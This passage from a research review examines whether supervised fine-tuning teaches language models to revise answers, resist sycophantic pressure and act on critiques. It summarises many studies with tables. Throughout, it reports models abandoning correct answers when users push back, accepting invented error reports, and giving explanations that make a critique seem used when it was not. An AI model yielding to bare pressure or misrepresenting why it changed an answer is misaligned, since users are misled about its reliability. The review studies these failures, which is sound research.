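Phi-3-mini's accuracy rises by 8 points in the version that revises the original model's answers. But in the last row, the trained model's first answers were already more accurate than those revisions, and revising them added almost nothing. Comparing the revisions only with the original model's answers is therefore unfair, as Kamoi and colleagues warned. The version that restarted each round kept a gain of about 3 points, so the training may have taught Phi-3-mini some revision. Qwen didn't benefit from revising in any version.

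Even these differences are approximate. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report the highest score across training rounds separately for first and second answers, so the two numbers in a table row may come from different rounds. They also choose the best rounds using the test questions, which somewhat inflates both scores. They conclude that small models can learn to correct themselves, but their results more clearly show that training on corrections can improve first answers, even though the loss covers only the second ones.

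*Self-Distillation Zero* may have done better because its model got the verdict, but the tasks also differ in how much a second attempt can help. A model can solve a mathematics problem again and notice that the answers disagree, while thinking longer about a fact it never learned won't usually help. The training sets were also of very different sizes, and only *Self-Distillation Zero* trained the model to write the whole sequence.

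### Corrections from a simulated user

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on corrections that included both a verdict that something was wrong and advice on what to do about it. They built 557 simulated services with working tools and databases, then had nine models of different sizes attempt tasks in them. An analyser found the first wrong step in each failed run. It also compared failed runs with successful ones to write rules for recovering from common mistakes.

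A simulated user turned the relevant rule into a message, which might point out that the agent had changed the wrong booking. The researchers restored the service to its state before the mistake, inserted the message after the wrong step and had the model being trained, Qwen3-8B, continue. If it completed the task, they used the continuation for SFT, with the user's message in the input. Such messages are much closer to ordinary human feedback than "incorrect, try again", and the model can't always predict the user's objection from the task alone.

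Dong and colleagues drew the errors from all nine models, apparently including the one they trained, so not all of the errors are the agent's own. Restoring the service undoes any damage, which gives the agent an easier start than it would have in practice. It learns to take the right step after a correction, but it doesn't practise reversing a payment or recovering a deleted file. Since every correction comes from a comparison with a successful run, the agent also sees few if any mistaken corrections.

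The tests have an agent complete tasks while tools fail or the user's messages contain disturbances. To measure how much the user corrections contributed, the researchers trained a version without them. It scored 43.0% instead of 45.9% on the first set of tasks, and 10.9% instead of 12.3% on the second. Removing the examples where the agent recovered without help from a user lowered the scores more, to 41.3% and 8.9%.

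This suggests that user corrections are useful training data, but the drops are small. Removing the corrections also leaves less data, and every version later went through RL and distillation. Dong and colleagues counted completed tasks in these tests, so the scores don't show how often the agent followed a correction when it got one.

### Choosing which revisions to keep

Filtering has clearer support. In a side experiment, the *Self-Distillation Zero* team trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They varied the source of the solutions and whether they removed the wrong ones:

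| Training data | Puzzles solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| The model's own revisions, unfiltered | 52.9% |
| The model's own first attempts, filtered | 55.2% |
| Solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, filtered | 60.5% |
| Solutions by GPT-4o, filtered | 61.7% |
| The model's own revisions, filtered | 63.0% |

Filtering the revisions added about 10 points, even though it reduced the number of examples from 6,500 to 5,900. The paper says that unfiltered revisions "actively hurt", but the model trained on them still did much better than the untrained one.

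The table only partly supports the idea that a model learns best from its own text. The model's filtered revisions were the best training data here, though only slightly better than GPT-4o's solutions, and its filtered first attempts were worse than solutions from either stronger model. Training on solutions from a copy of the model that had already gone through RL gave a score of 88%. That copy could solve about 91% of the puzzles, so its solutions were probably better as well as closer to the model's own text. All these scores are for first answers, so we still don't know how much filtering improves revision.

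Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared a strict filter, which kept only examples where a wrong answer became right, with a looser one that also kept examples where a right answer stayed right. When Phi-3-mini wrote its own first answers, its best second-answer accuracy was 39.4% with the strict filter and 35.6% with the looser one, although scores with the looser filter varied widely. When the original model wrote the first answers, both filters reached 37.4%. The looser filter added examples of keeping a right answer, so the two training sets differed in content as well as size.

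### What separates the successes from the failures

| Study | Whose errors? | Does the model get a verdict? | How did researchers choose the corrections? | What does the score count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Planted in training; planted and natural in the test | No | They used the known correct step | Errors noticed and errors fixed |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Claude's in training; caused by steering in the test | No | Claude wrote them to a set format | Restarts and improvements |
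| *Self-Correction Bench* | Reasoning models' in training; planted in the test | No | They sampled short examples from existing data | Right final answers, as a ratio |
| *Self-Distillation Zero* | The model's own | Yes | They kept revisions with a right final answer | Right second answers |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | The original or trained model's own | No | They kept revisions that became right, or also those that stayed right | Right second answers |
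| Dong and colleagues | Nine models' | In training, a user says what to fix | They kept continuations that completed the task | Completed tasks |

Training on the model's own errors doesn't guarantee success. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried this and got small gains at best, as Kumar and colleagues had with Gemini. It also isn't always necessary. *Self-Correction Bench* reports a large improvement from training on other models' reasoning, although only on planted errors.

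These studies isolate the source of the errors better than any other condition. Wu and colleagues tested the same trained model on planted and natural errors and scored it the same way on both, so the difference in results must come from the errors. But natural errors are also concentrated at steps that are hard for the model, so the difference could be due to either the errors' source or the steps' difficulty. To separate these explanations, researchers could plant errors at steps where the model usually fails and compare them with natural errors at the same steps. If the model fixed both equally rarely, difficulty would be the better explanation.

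Difficulty would also explain several other results. "Wait" helped with planted errors that models could already fix, and restarts worked much better once McKenzie and colleagues turned off the steering. When correction failed in these studies, the cause of the mistake was often still there on the second attempt. SFT on corrections may work best when the model can already produce a better answer and only needs to be prompted to look for it.

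These studies can't separate the effect of the verdict from the effects of almost all the other differences between them. *Self-Distillation Zero* gave the model the verdict in both training and the revision test, and no other study here used the same model and tasks without it. A fairly simple experiment would be to train one copy of Qwen3-4B with the verdict and another with a neutral request to check, using the same first answers and revisions, then test each copy both ways. If the copy trained with the verdict improved its answers only when given the verdict, SFT would have taught it to act on reliable feedback but not to find its own mistakes.

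## Can supervised training teach a model when to keep its answer?

Correction data mostly shows a model giving up a wrong answer. Researchers who study sycophancy have instead used SFT to make models keep right answers when a user disagrees. It is hard to do this without also teaching the model to ignore users who are right.

### Making the user's opinion irrelevant

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They used Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models with 8 to 540 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT on instructions. That SFT had made the models more sycophantic. The 8B model repeated a user's stated opinion 26% more often than it had before SFT. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found the same pattern in three newer model families, using questions from the same collection. These models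 agreed with the user's view 71–72% of the time before SFT and 80–92% after it, although SFT had made them less likely to abandon right answers when rebutted.

Wei and colleagues built their training data by turning labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" has positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented professor agrees or disagrees with the claim and asks whether the model agrees with it. The professor's view is unrelated to whether the claim is true, and the target answer is always correct, so a model can't lower its loss by using that view.

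This only works if the model can tell whether the claim is true. If it can't, it has no better basis for its answer than the user's opinion, and the training teaches it to agree or disagree at random. The researchers therefore tested each model on the claims without the opinions and dropped every claim it got wrong. The 62B model trained with this filter rejected nearly every false sum, even when the user endorsed it, but it behaved erratically when trained without the filter.

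After training, all the models repeated the user's opinion less often on questions with no right answer, by 4.7–10.0%. The larger models also stopped endorsing incorrect sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 to agree with a user, but the 8B model started endorsing all of them.

Every sum in that test was false, so a model that always disagreed would have got a perfect score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the models would agree with true sums. The training data does contain true claims, which makes blanket disagreement less likely. But in these examples the user gives an opinion without a reason, and does so before the model has answered. The examples can teach a model to disregard an opinion, but they include no case where the user's opinion should affect its answer.

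### Training to resist, to update, or both

Ma and colleagues tested what happens to the other side, using the two follow-ups described earlier. *Yielding* means abandoning a right answer when the user names a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?" *Updating* means fixing a wrong answer after a reference note, which appears either on its own or as the user's claim.

The experiments used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure people and things), AQuA (algebra problems) and EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims). Before training, every model updated its answer less often when the note came as the user's own claim. Llama-3.1-8B updated 53.9% of the time instead of 60.7%, even though it yielded to most of the user's bare objections.

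Each model went through SFT on three sets of examples. In the first set the model keeps a right answer under pressure, in the second it revises its answer when given evidence, and the third combines the two. In a resistance example based on the earlier jacket problem, the model would answer €54, the user would suggest €52, and the model would repeat €54. In an updating example, the model would start with €52, receive a note explaining that the second discount applies to the reduced price, and change its answer to €54.

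The first three columns of numbers below are average changes in percentage points, calculated from the published results for all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

| SFT examples | Yielding | Updating on a plain note | Updating on the user's claim | Met their aim | Counted as a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −12.5 | −4.9 | −3.4 | 13 of 16 | 9 |
| Update on evidence | +3.6 | +2.4 | +4.0 | 14 of 16 | 9 |
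| Both | −9.5 | +2.4 | +1.5 | 13 of 16 | 6 |

Training a model only to resist yielding, or only to update its answer, tended to damage the other behaviour. Training on both kept about three quarters of the reduction in yielding and slightly improved updating.

The last column counts trade-offs, which Ma and colleagues define differently depending on the training. Resistance training meets its aim if yielding falls at all, and updating training meets its aim if either updating rate rises. For these two, a trade-off means that the training met its aim but the other behaviour got worse. For training on both, it means any mixture of better and worse results, whether or not the training met its aims. Nine of the 16 combinations improved on all three measures, six were mixed and one got worse on all three. The three combinations that missed their aims were all on AQuA.

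These trade-offs have no minimum size, so some are tiny. After training on both, Llama-3.2-3B yielded 19.6 points less on TruthfulQA and updated 10.2 points more on plain notes, but this counts as a trade-off because updating on the user's claims fell by 0.3 points. That fall is smaller than the effect of a single answer, about 1.4 points, since the test had roughly 70 wrong first answers. Resistance training on AQuA lowered the same model's updating by 14.7 points, but this doesn't count as a trade-off because yielding also rose slightly.

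### A large trade-off, worked through

The biggest loss came when Llama-3.2-3B was tested on EX-FEVER after resistance training. Yielding fell by 17.6 points and updating on plain notes by 30.4. If the model started from the rates Ma and colleagues measured on a separate half of the dataset, it would get 597 of 1,000 claims right at first and abandon 578 of those answers under pressure. It would also use the note to fix 350 of the 403 it got wrong. After training, it would abandon about 473 right answers, 105 fewer than before, and fix about 227 wrong ones, 123 fewer than before.

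The starting rates suggest that the model wasn't weighing the evidence very carefully before training. It changed 97% of its right answers under pressure and 87% of its wrong ones after a note. On a true-or-false question, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so a model that switched after almost any second message would get similar scores without using the note. Part of the updating lost in training may therefore have been indiscriminate switching. Even so, the trained model looks worse at telling the two situations apart, since by the same estimate it changes its answer after 79% of bare objections but only 56% of notes.

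This case is also unusual. In the other eight trade-offs from resistance training, updating on plain notes fell by between 0.9 and 9.5 points.

Resistance training may have done relatively little on EX-FEVER because the training examples apparently came from cases where the model had already kept its right answer. Llama-3.1-8B's published accuracy and yielding rates imply that it kept 336 right answers under pressure on the questions used to build the training data, and its resistance set has exactly 336 examples. For the other models, the two totals match to within three. Only about 19 of Llama-3.2-3B's 233 examples came from EX-FEVER. Selecting a model's own successes, as in rejection sampling, gives it the fewest examples of the questions it fails most often.

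Preference training, which also penalises the wrong reply, didn't combine the two aims better than SFT. Using the same examples for both behaviours, it met both aims in 10 of 16 combinations, compared with 13 for SFT, and improved all three measures in nine, the same as SFT. Its side effects could also be much larger. Preference training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure reduced the model's updating on EX-FEVER by 53.7 points, compared with 9.5 for SFT. Preference training on resistance examples made Qwen3-8B yield more on all four datasets.

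### What the examples leave undecided

All of this training includes the feedback, whereas single-turn SFT can change only as a side effect how often a model turns right answers into wrong ones. What a model learns depends on which rules fit the examples. Resistance examples always end with the first answer repeated, so a model can fit them by never changing its answer. The right-to-right examples in the Gemini experiments had the same weakness, and they too protected right answers but reduced corrections. Updating examples always end with a new answer, which encourages a model to change its answer every time.

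Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed this earlier with trivia debates between two models. They trained separate copies to resist wrong arguments, to accept right ones, or to do both, with the same amount of data each time. Training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist raised its success at defending right answers from 27% to 55%, but lowered its success at accepting right corrections from 59% to 19%. Training it on a balanced mix brought these rates to 62% and 60%, respectively. Their method used a short stage of SFT followed by preference training, so the result can't be attributed to SFT alone.

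The probabilities that the balanced 8B model gave its current answer and the alternative predicted with about 96% accuracy whether it would switch. Knowing whether the alternative was correct improved the prediction little. The model had apparently learned to pick whichever answer it gave the higher probability. That rule is sensible when the model is accurate on the subject, but it won't help when a user suggests a correct answer that the model considers unlikely.

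Training on both behaviours rules out "always keep" and "always change", but a model could still learn to change its answer when given a reference note and keep it when asked "Are you sure?", without checking the note's content. Ma and colleagues' data allow this shortcut because reference notes always support the right answer and bare objections always follow a right answer. The tests wouldn't reveal it, because they contain no misleading notes.

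Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, designed a test that makes this harder. The model has to infer which of two hidden states is true from signals of known reliability, and then a user disagrees. The prompt says how reliable the user is, which determines whether the disagreement is evidence or only pressure. Suppose the signals favour state A by 3 to 1 and the user says B. If the user is right 80% of the time, their answer favours B by 4 to 1, which raises the probability of B to 4/7, or about 57%. If the user is right only half the time, their answer adds no evidence and A stays at 75%.

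Before training, Qwen2.5-7B was only slightly more likely to switch its answer when an expert disagreed with it (60% of the time) than when the user was no more accurate than a coin toss (54%). After SFT on resisting pressure alone, it resisted in all 125 test cases where the pressure was worded in unfamiliar ways, but it updated on evidence only 1% of the time, compared with 88% without training. After SFT on both aims, it could both resist pressure and update on evidence when the wording was similar to that used in training. Yang and Yeung report signs that this model had memorised templates, though they don't give its scores on new ones. They use SFT as a baseline for their own method, which edits the model's internal activity.

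### Do yielding and updating share a mechanism?

Ma and colleagues suggest that the trade-off arises because the two behaviours rely on the same parts of the network. They examined the models before this training and estimated how much each neuron's reaction to the follow-up message shifted the odds between the right and the wrong answer. They then listed the 50 most influential neurons for pressure and the 50 most influential for evidence. On TruthfulQA, the lists shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model, whereas two random lists would almost never share any.

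They also compared the average change in the models' internal activity after each kind of message, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity averaged between 0.40 and 0.84 for every combination of model and dataset.

To check that the neurons matter, the researchers ran the models without feedback and copied in the neurons' activity from runs with feedback. Copying the top 5,000 neurons on PopQA reproduced 63–85% of the message's effect on the odds. The neurons therefore contribute to each behaviour, but this doesn't establish that a mechanism specific to changing one's mind drives both. Any second message requires the model to read it, refer back to the question and answer again, which could produce much of the overlap. A better comparison would use the neurons involved in responding to a neutral message,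 such as a request to repeat the answer, instead of randomly chosen neurons.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) shows that a high cosine can be misleading. Lee compared the internal differences between keeping and changing an answer when the first answer was right with the same differences when it was wrong, and found a cosine of 0.785. Lee withdrew this measurement as evidence of a shared mechanism because shuffling the labels, which made the groups meaningless, still gave values of 0.6 to 0.9. Ma and colleagues compared different things, so this doesn't refute their result, but their cosines need a similar control.

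Lee then ran a more direct test, training a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict when they would correct a wrong answer, then using it to predict when they would abandon a right one. The classifier improved on predictions from the models' confidence alone when replies were cut off at 96 or 256 tokens, but added nothing when replies could run to 1,024 tokens. This suggests that a general tendency to switch drives both behaviours mainly when a model has little room to reason.

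Even if the behaviours share neurons at first, SFT changes the connections between those neurons. The nine combinations that improved on all three measures are direct evidence that the overlap doesn't always prevent such improvement.

### Scoring selectivity

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, use a single score for how well a model distinguishes good suggestions from bad ones. They ask a four-option question and then suggest a wrong option if the first answer was right, or the right option if it was wrong. *Selectivity* is

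$$S = U - F$$

where $U$ is the share of wrong answers that the model replaces with the right suggestion, and $F$ is the share of right answers that it abandons after a wrong one. A model that always follows suggestions scores 0, as does one that never changes its answer.

The same subtraction roughly summarizes Ma and colleagues' SFT results, with plain notes in place of right suggestions. On average, resistance training raised selectivity by 7.6 points, updating training lowered it by 1.2, and training on both raised it by 11.9.

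A suggestion without a reason is harder for a model to judge than a note, because the model has to rely on its existing knowledge. Nee and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 or earlier, and the table below shows six of them. The last column is calculated from the others and shows how accuracy would change if the model received a wrong suggestion after every right answer and a right suggestion after every wrong answer.

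| Model | First answers right | Right answers abandoned ($F$) | Wrong answers fixed ($U$) | Selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 | +6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 62.8 | −12.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9% | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 | −7.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 | +3.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.5% | 100% | 100% | 0 | −37.0 |
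| Gemma3-4B | 65.1% | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 | −20.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 is much more selective than GPT-4o-mini but would lose accuracy here, while GPT-4o-mini would gain. Selectivity gives both rates equal weight, although an accurate model has many more right answers to lose. With first-answer accuracy $a$, the suggestions help overall only if $(1-a)U$ exceeds $aF$, which Lee rearranges into a break-even rule:

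$$a < \frac{U}{U+F}$$

The break-even point is 89% for GPT-4o-mini, well above its accuracy of 79.1%, and 81% for Claude Sonnet 4, below its accuracy of 92.9%. The right balance for a training set therefore depends on how often the model is right and how often its users are right.

Newer models also vary widely in how readily they adopt suggestions, as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did in the comparison by Shapira and colleagues.

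The response format probably affects these scores too. Nee and colleagues asked for a single letter and limited the small models they ran themselves, including Gemma3-4B, to four tokens, which left no room for reasoning. In Lee's tests, where the user only expressed doubt, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers with a 96-token reply limit and 43.2% with a 1,024-token limit. The share of right answers it abandoned rose much less, from 8.4% to 13.6%. With the longer limit, the challenge raised accuracy by 5.7 points instead of lowering it by 1.3, without any further training.

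## Does a better second answer show that the model used the feedback?

Suppose a model says the jacket costs €52, a user explains that the second discount applies to the reduced price, and the model then correctly answers €54. It could have reached that answer in at least three ways without reasoning from the explanation.

| What led to the better answer | In the jacket example | Control that exposes it |
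|---|---|---|
| A fresh attempt | The model gets €54 on some tries anyway, and this was one of them | Resampling: ask the question again without the first answer or the feedback |
| Solving the problem again because a message arrived | "Are you sure?" would have had the same effect | Neutral or irrelevant feedback |
| Copying | The explanation ended with "so it's €54" | Feedback checked for leaks, with the answer removed |

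Aneesh and colleagues' chemistry study used both a fresh attempt and a neutral review as comparisons. Many experiments compare revised answers only with first answers.

### Feedback or just another try?

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) gave early evidence that a better later answer may not come from using the feedback. It tested GPT-4 on 100 graph-colouring puzzles, where the aim is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. GPT-4 solved 16% at the first try and about 40% when a program checked its answers and gave it up to 15 more chances. Telling it only "This is not correct" helped about as much as giving it a full list of the errors. Drawing 15 independent answers and having the program pick out a correct one also helped about as much.

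GPT-4 did respond to the details of the feedback, though. When the program named a pair of connected points with the same colour, GPT-4 fixed that pair 94% of the time. But it complied just as often when the program reported an error that wasn't there. Fixing the named error also didn't get it much closer to a solution, presumably because recolouring a point often makes it match another point it's connected to.

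Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared retries with and without feedback in programming. Small Qwen2.5-Coder models attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries at each one they failed. On each retry, the models received either the task alone, the task with their failed program and a notice that it was wrong, or the task with the failed program and the test output. Yen and colleagues made the same comparison with larger models, allowing five attempts at each of 45 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Because the two studies used different tasks, only results within a row are comparable.

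| Model | Task only | Failed program and a notice | Failed program and test output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks at first. Its score was 12.2 points higher after repair with test output, but 18.3 points higher after fresh attempts. Showing the model its failed program led to a score 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts did, and adding the test output didn't narrow that gap.

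Verma attributes the loss to *anchoring*, meaning that the model edits its failed program when it would do better to start over. Across the three sizes, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt when the model could see it, compared with 2–14% when it couldn't. Models repeated themselves less when asked to diagnose the failure in words first, but they still didn't clearly beat fresh attempts at any size. The loss was largest for weak models, which makes sense because a weak model's first program is probably a worse place to start. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which solved only 20% of the tasks at first, lost 13.8 points from seeing its failed program.

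For the larger models, the test output raised scores by 18 to 36 points over a bare notice, so resampling doesn't always account for the whole gain. Part of this gain may come from a leak, however, because the output shows the expected results of up to two failed tests, and those tests help decide whether the next attempt passes. The output can also supply details missing from the task description. In 15 of the 100 coding tasks Yen and colleagues started with, the tests call a function not named in the prompt. They excluded those tasks from these scores but warn that other defects may remain.

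Critiques written in words can also improve answers more than resampling does. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), agents that revised using a critic's diagnosis gained more reward than agents that tried again with the same budget, and this advantage grew late in training.

### Feedback about a different mistake

Resampling doesn't show whether a model reads the critique or only notices that someone has objected. One way to find out is to send a plausible critique of a mistake the model didn't make. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, did this with models that play students, which researchers use to train and evaluate tutors. The model gets a mathematics problem and a wrong answer that comes from a known misconception, and has to reply as a student who believes that answer. A simulated teacher sends one of three messages:

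- *Targeted feedback* addresses the misconception behind the answer.
- *Misaligned feedback* addresses a different misconception about the same kind of problem.
- *Generic feedback* is always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

A convincing student should need the right explanation before changing their mind. The *Selective Flip Score* (SFS) measures this:

$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

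where $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of cases in which the model switches to the right answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback.

Do and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters on arithmetic problems (Malrule) and real multiple-choice questions (Eedi). The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, corrected 96% of the Malrule answers after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback, for a score of 0.02. No model scored above 0.14 on either set, even when prompted to consider whether the feedback fitted its reasoning.

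One problem asks for $x$ when $|x+1| = -14$, and the student answered 13. The equation has no solution, because an absolute value can't be negative. The misaligned feedback warned against splitting up the expression inside the bars, which has nothing to do with the mistake. Qwen3-80B-Thinking replied that it had totally forgotten that absolute values can't be negative, and gave the right answer. A reader of this exchange would probably think the feedback had helped.

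Re-solving the problem is a fault here because the model is supposed to act as a student with a misconception. In an assistant, it would often be harmless or even desirable, because all three messages correctly imply that the answer is wrong, and users generally want the right answer more than a faithful response to a bad critique. But re-solving can still mislead a user who takes the corrected answer as proof that their explanation was right, and it won't help with problems the model can't solve unaided.

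These models may be able to use a critique despite their low scores. GPT-OSS-120B already corrected about 93.5% of its answers after the two control messages, so even perfect use of targeted feedback would have given it a score of only about 0.065. A test of whether a model can use a critique has to include problems hard enough that the model needs one.

Do and colleagues then tried SFT on replies written by GPT-4o-mini. These replies accept targeted feedback and correct the answer, but keep the wrong answer or express confusion after the other two messages. Training on 6,000 to 7,000 of them raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.555 on Malrule and 0.250 on Eedi, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.447 and 0.090. RL after SFT raised most scores further. Models trained on one dataset also improved on the other.

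This is the most direct evidence that SFT can make revision depend on the critique's content, but the score may overstate the effect. SFS is the average of two gaps, $F_T - F_M$ and $F_T - F_G$. Generic feedback is always the same sentence, so a model can learn to keep its answer whenever that sentence appears, and this alone could raise its score by almost 0.5. The final scores on Malrule are too high for that to be the whole explanation. Targeted feedback must have led to a correction at least 13 percentage points more often than misaligned feedback for Qwen, and at least 17 for Llama. On Eedi, learning to keep the answer after the generic sentence could account for the entire gain.

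The training may also have made the models less responsive to good critiques. Do and colleagues describe the correction rate after generic feedback as near-optimal following SFT, which in their setup means close to zero. If that is right, and if targeted feedback worked at least as well as misaligned feedback, Qwen's score on Eedi implies that it corrected at most about half of its answers after targeted feedback, compared with 95% before training. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that SFT largely preserved these corrections. An assistant trained this way would also keep a wrong answer when a user rightly told it to try again.

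### Near-ideal feedback with the answer hidden

Copying is a particular risk when the critic knows the answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to give models the best possible feedback without letting them copy. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, was given the correct answer, a worked solution where one existed, and all of the tested model's earlier attempts. It explained what had gone wrong, and a filter blanked out the final answer in its explanation. The tested model had up to ten rounds to get the problem right.

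All five models, now superseded, levelled off below their "target accuracy", Jiang and colleagues' term for the accuracy the models would reach if they acted on all the sound feedback. Even the best models ended 15–25% below it on competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and 3–8% below on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). On multiplication in base 16, no model scored above 20%.

Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems when the feedback included explanations and about 46.7% when it gave only a verdict, a difference of 8 problems out of 30. But the explanations left intermediate steps visible even though they hid the final answer. Jiang and colleagues saw this problem in five-digit multiplication, where they also hid the partial products because otherwise the model would only have had to add them up. Following someone else's steps is one way to use feedback, but it's much easier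 than working out a correction from a description of the mistake.

Final accuracy can be misleading on GPQA. Maverick reached 96.5% when the feedback included explanations, but ten random guesses among the four options would include the right one about 94% of the time. When told only whether its answers were right, Maverick reached about 86%, worse than guessing. Jiang and colleagues noticed that on multiple-choice tests the models often kept returning to the same one or two options even after learning that those options were wrong.

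Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 never fixed. It attributed 63–100% of them, depending on the test, to resistance to feedback, and human labels agreed with it 96% of the time. I'd be cautious about the word "resistance", because a model that understands a critique but can't fix the error could look much the same. In one published example, Llama 4 Scout answers that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback includes a hint that a different crop came first, but Scout answers wheat again. It should have tried another option, though the feedback gave no fact that would point to the right one.

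Jiang and colleagues tested four possible explanations for the remaining gap:

- Confidence: the probability a model gave its first answer didn't reliably predict how much it improved.
- Familiarity: questions about well-known people and things were no harder or easier to correct in any consistent way.
- Complexity: Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although the six-digit problems are harder.
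- Shared hard questions: three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. The overlap ranged from 0.7% of all failed questions on five-digit multiplication to 36% on AIME.

Sampling more randomly in later rounds barely helped. Discarding answers that the model had already given helped more but didn't close the gap. Anchoring remains a plausible cause, since every new prompt contained all the earlier attempts and there was no condition without them. Jiang and colleagues suggest SFT or RL as the most promising next step, but they didn't have the computing power to test either thoroughly.

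### What revisions actually change

Yen and colleagues looked at the revisions themselves, using newer models than *Feedback Friction* did. In programming, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

In one of the faulty tasks, the test output showed the name of the function the tests called. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its first program twice without changes. On its fourth attempt, it pointed out that the names didn't match and called this a copy-paste error in the task, but kept the old name. Sonnet 4.6 changed the name on its second attempt and passed. A reader who saw only Qwen's explanation would have thought it had understood the feedback.

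For a broader sample, Claude Opus 5.5 compared each of 842 revisions with the feedback that came before it. The tasks covered programming, following detailed instructions, and specialist knowledge.

| How much of the feedback the revision addressed | Revisions | Success of the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 (22%) | Almost never passed |
| Some | 289 (34%) | Passed more often |
| All | 367 (44%) | Passed most often, but many still failed |

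A second model, Claude Sonnet, labelled a sample of the revisions and agreed on the category in 80% of cases. Agreement was lowest on the specialist tasks, so these shares are approximate.

Revisions that addressed all the feedback could still fail because they broke something that had been right. This was more common in the instruction-following and specialist tasks, where an answer has to meet many requirements. GPT-5.2 had five attempts at writing a podcast review that met 18 requirements. Its first four attempts failed four, three, two and one of them. The fifth fixed the last failure but broke a requirement that the previous two attempts had met, so it never passed. Scoring only final success would give this the same score as five identical failures.

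Losses like this look rare when averaged over requirements. Five models given critiques from a model that knew the grading criteria lost 2.1% of the specialist-task requirements that their first attempts had met. But this figure compares the first attempt with the best later one, so it misses requirements lost in the other attempts. Even a low rate can matter a lot when an answer has to meet every requirement.

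### What final accuracy leaves unmeasured

Most supervised baselines in this literature have an accuracy score for second answers, and some also have counts of corrections and harmful changes. These measures leave open at least four questions about how the model responded to the feedback.

1. Did the model repair the fault that the critique named? There appears to be no published measurement of this after SFT. Wu and colleagues counted how many errors a model fixed after SFT, but the model had to find those errors itself.

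2. Did it keep the sound parts of a wrong answer? This also seems to be unmeasured after SFT. Counts of harmful changes leave out correct steps or requirements that a model loses while revising an answer that was already wrong. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuned models made small edits, which would preserve sound parts and mistakes alike.

3. Does the response depend on the quality of the critique? Do and colleagues found large gains after SFT on one set of problems and less convincing ones on the other. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, got a less encouraging result by changing the training data. One copy of a small code model trained on 1,964 examples that matched failed programs with their real errors. Another trained on the same errors after a shuffle had assigned them to the wrong tasks. With four tries at each of 40 hard tasks, the copy trained on real errors passed the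 visible tests on 8, the same as the untrained model, while the copy trained on shuffled errors passed them on 10. The test is too small to show that the content made no difference, but it gives no sign that the model learned from it.

4. Does the improvement last over several turns? After SFT, the evidence covers accuracy over repeated attempts, but apparently not whether a particular correction survives further discussion. Kumar and colleagues' Pair-SFT model stopped improving after its second attempt. Mu and colleagues' test stops at the first right answer, and most of the RISE scores come from a majority vote over all the turns, so both can hide a later reversal. Do and colleagues also ran a test in which the student first explained its wrong answer and then received feedback, but only on models without their training.

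## Is reinforcement learning what supervised training lacks?

Papers that find SFT inadequate often propose an RL method that does better, but the switch usually changes several things at once.

| | SFT on recorded corrections | RL on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Whose mistakes the model practises on | An earlier version's, or another model's | Its own current ones |
| What happens to failed attempts | Researchers usually discard them | Training makes them less likely |
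| What counts as success | Whatever passed the filter | Whatever the reward favours |

Discarding failures matters less than it might seem. RL follows the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest:

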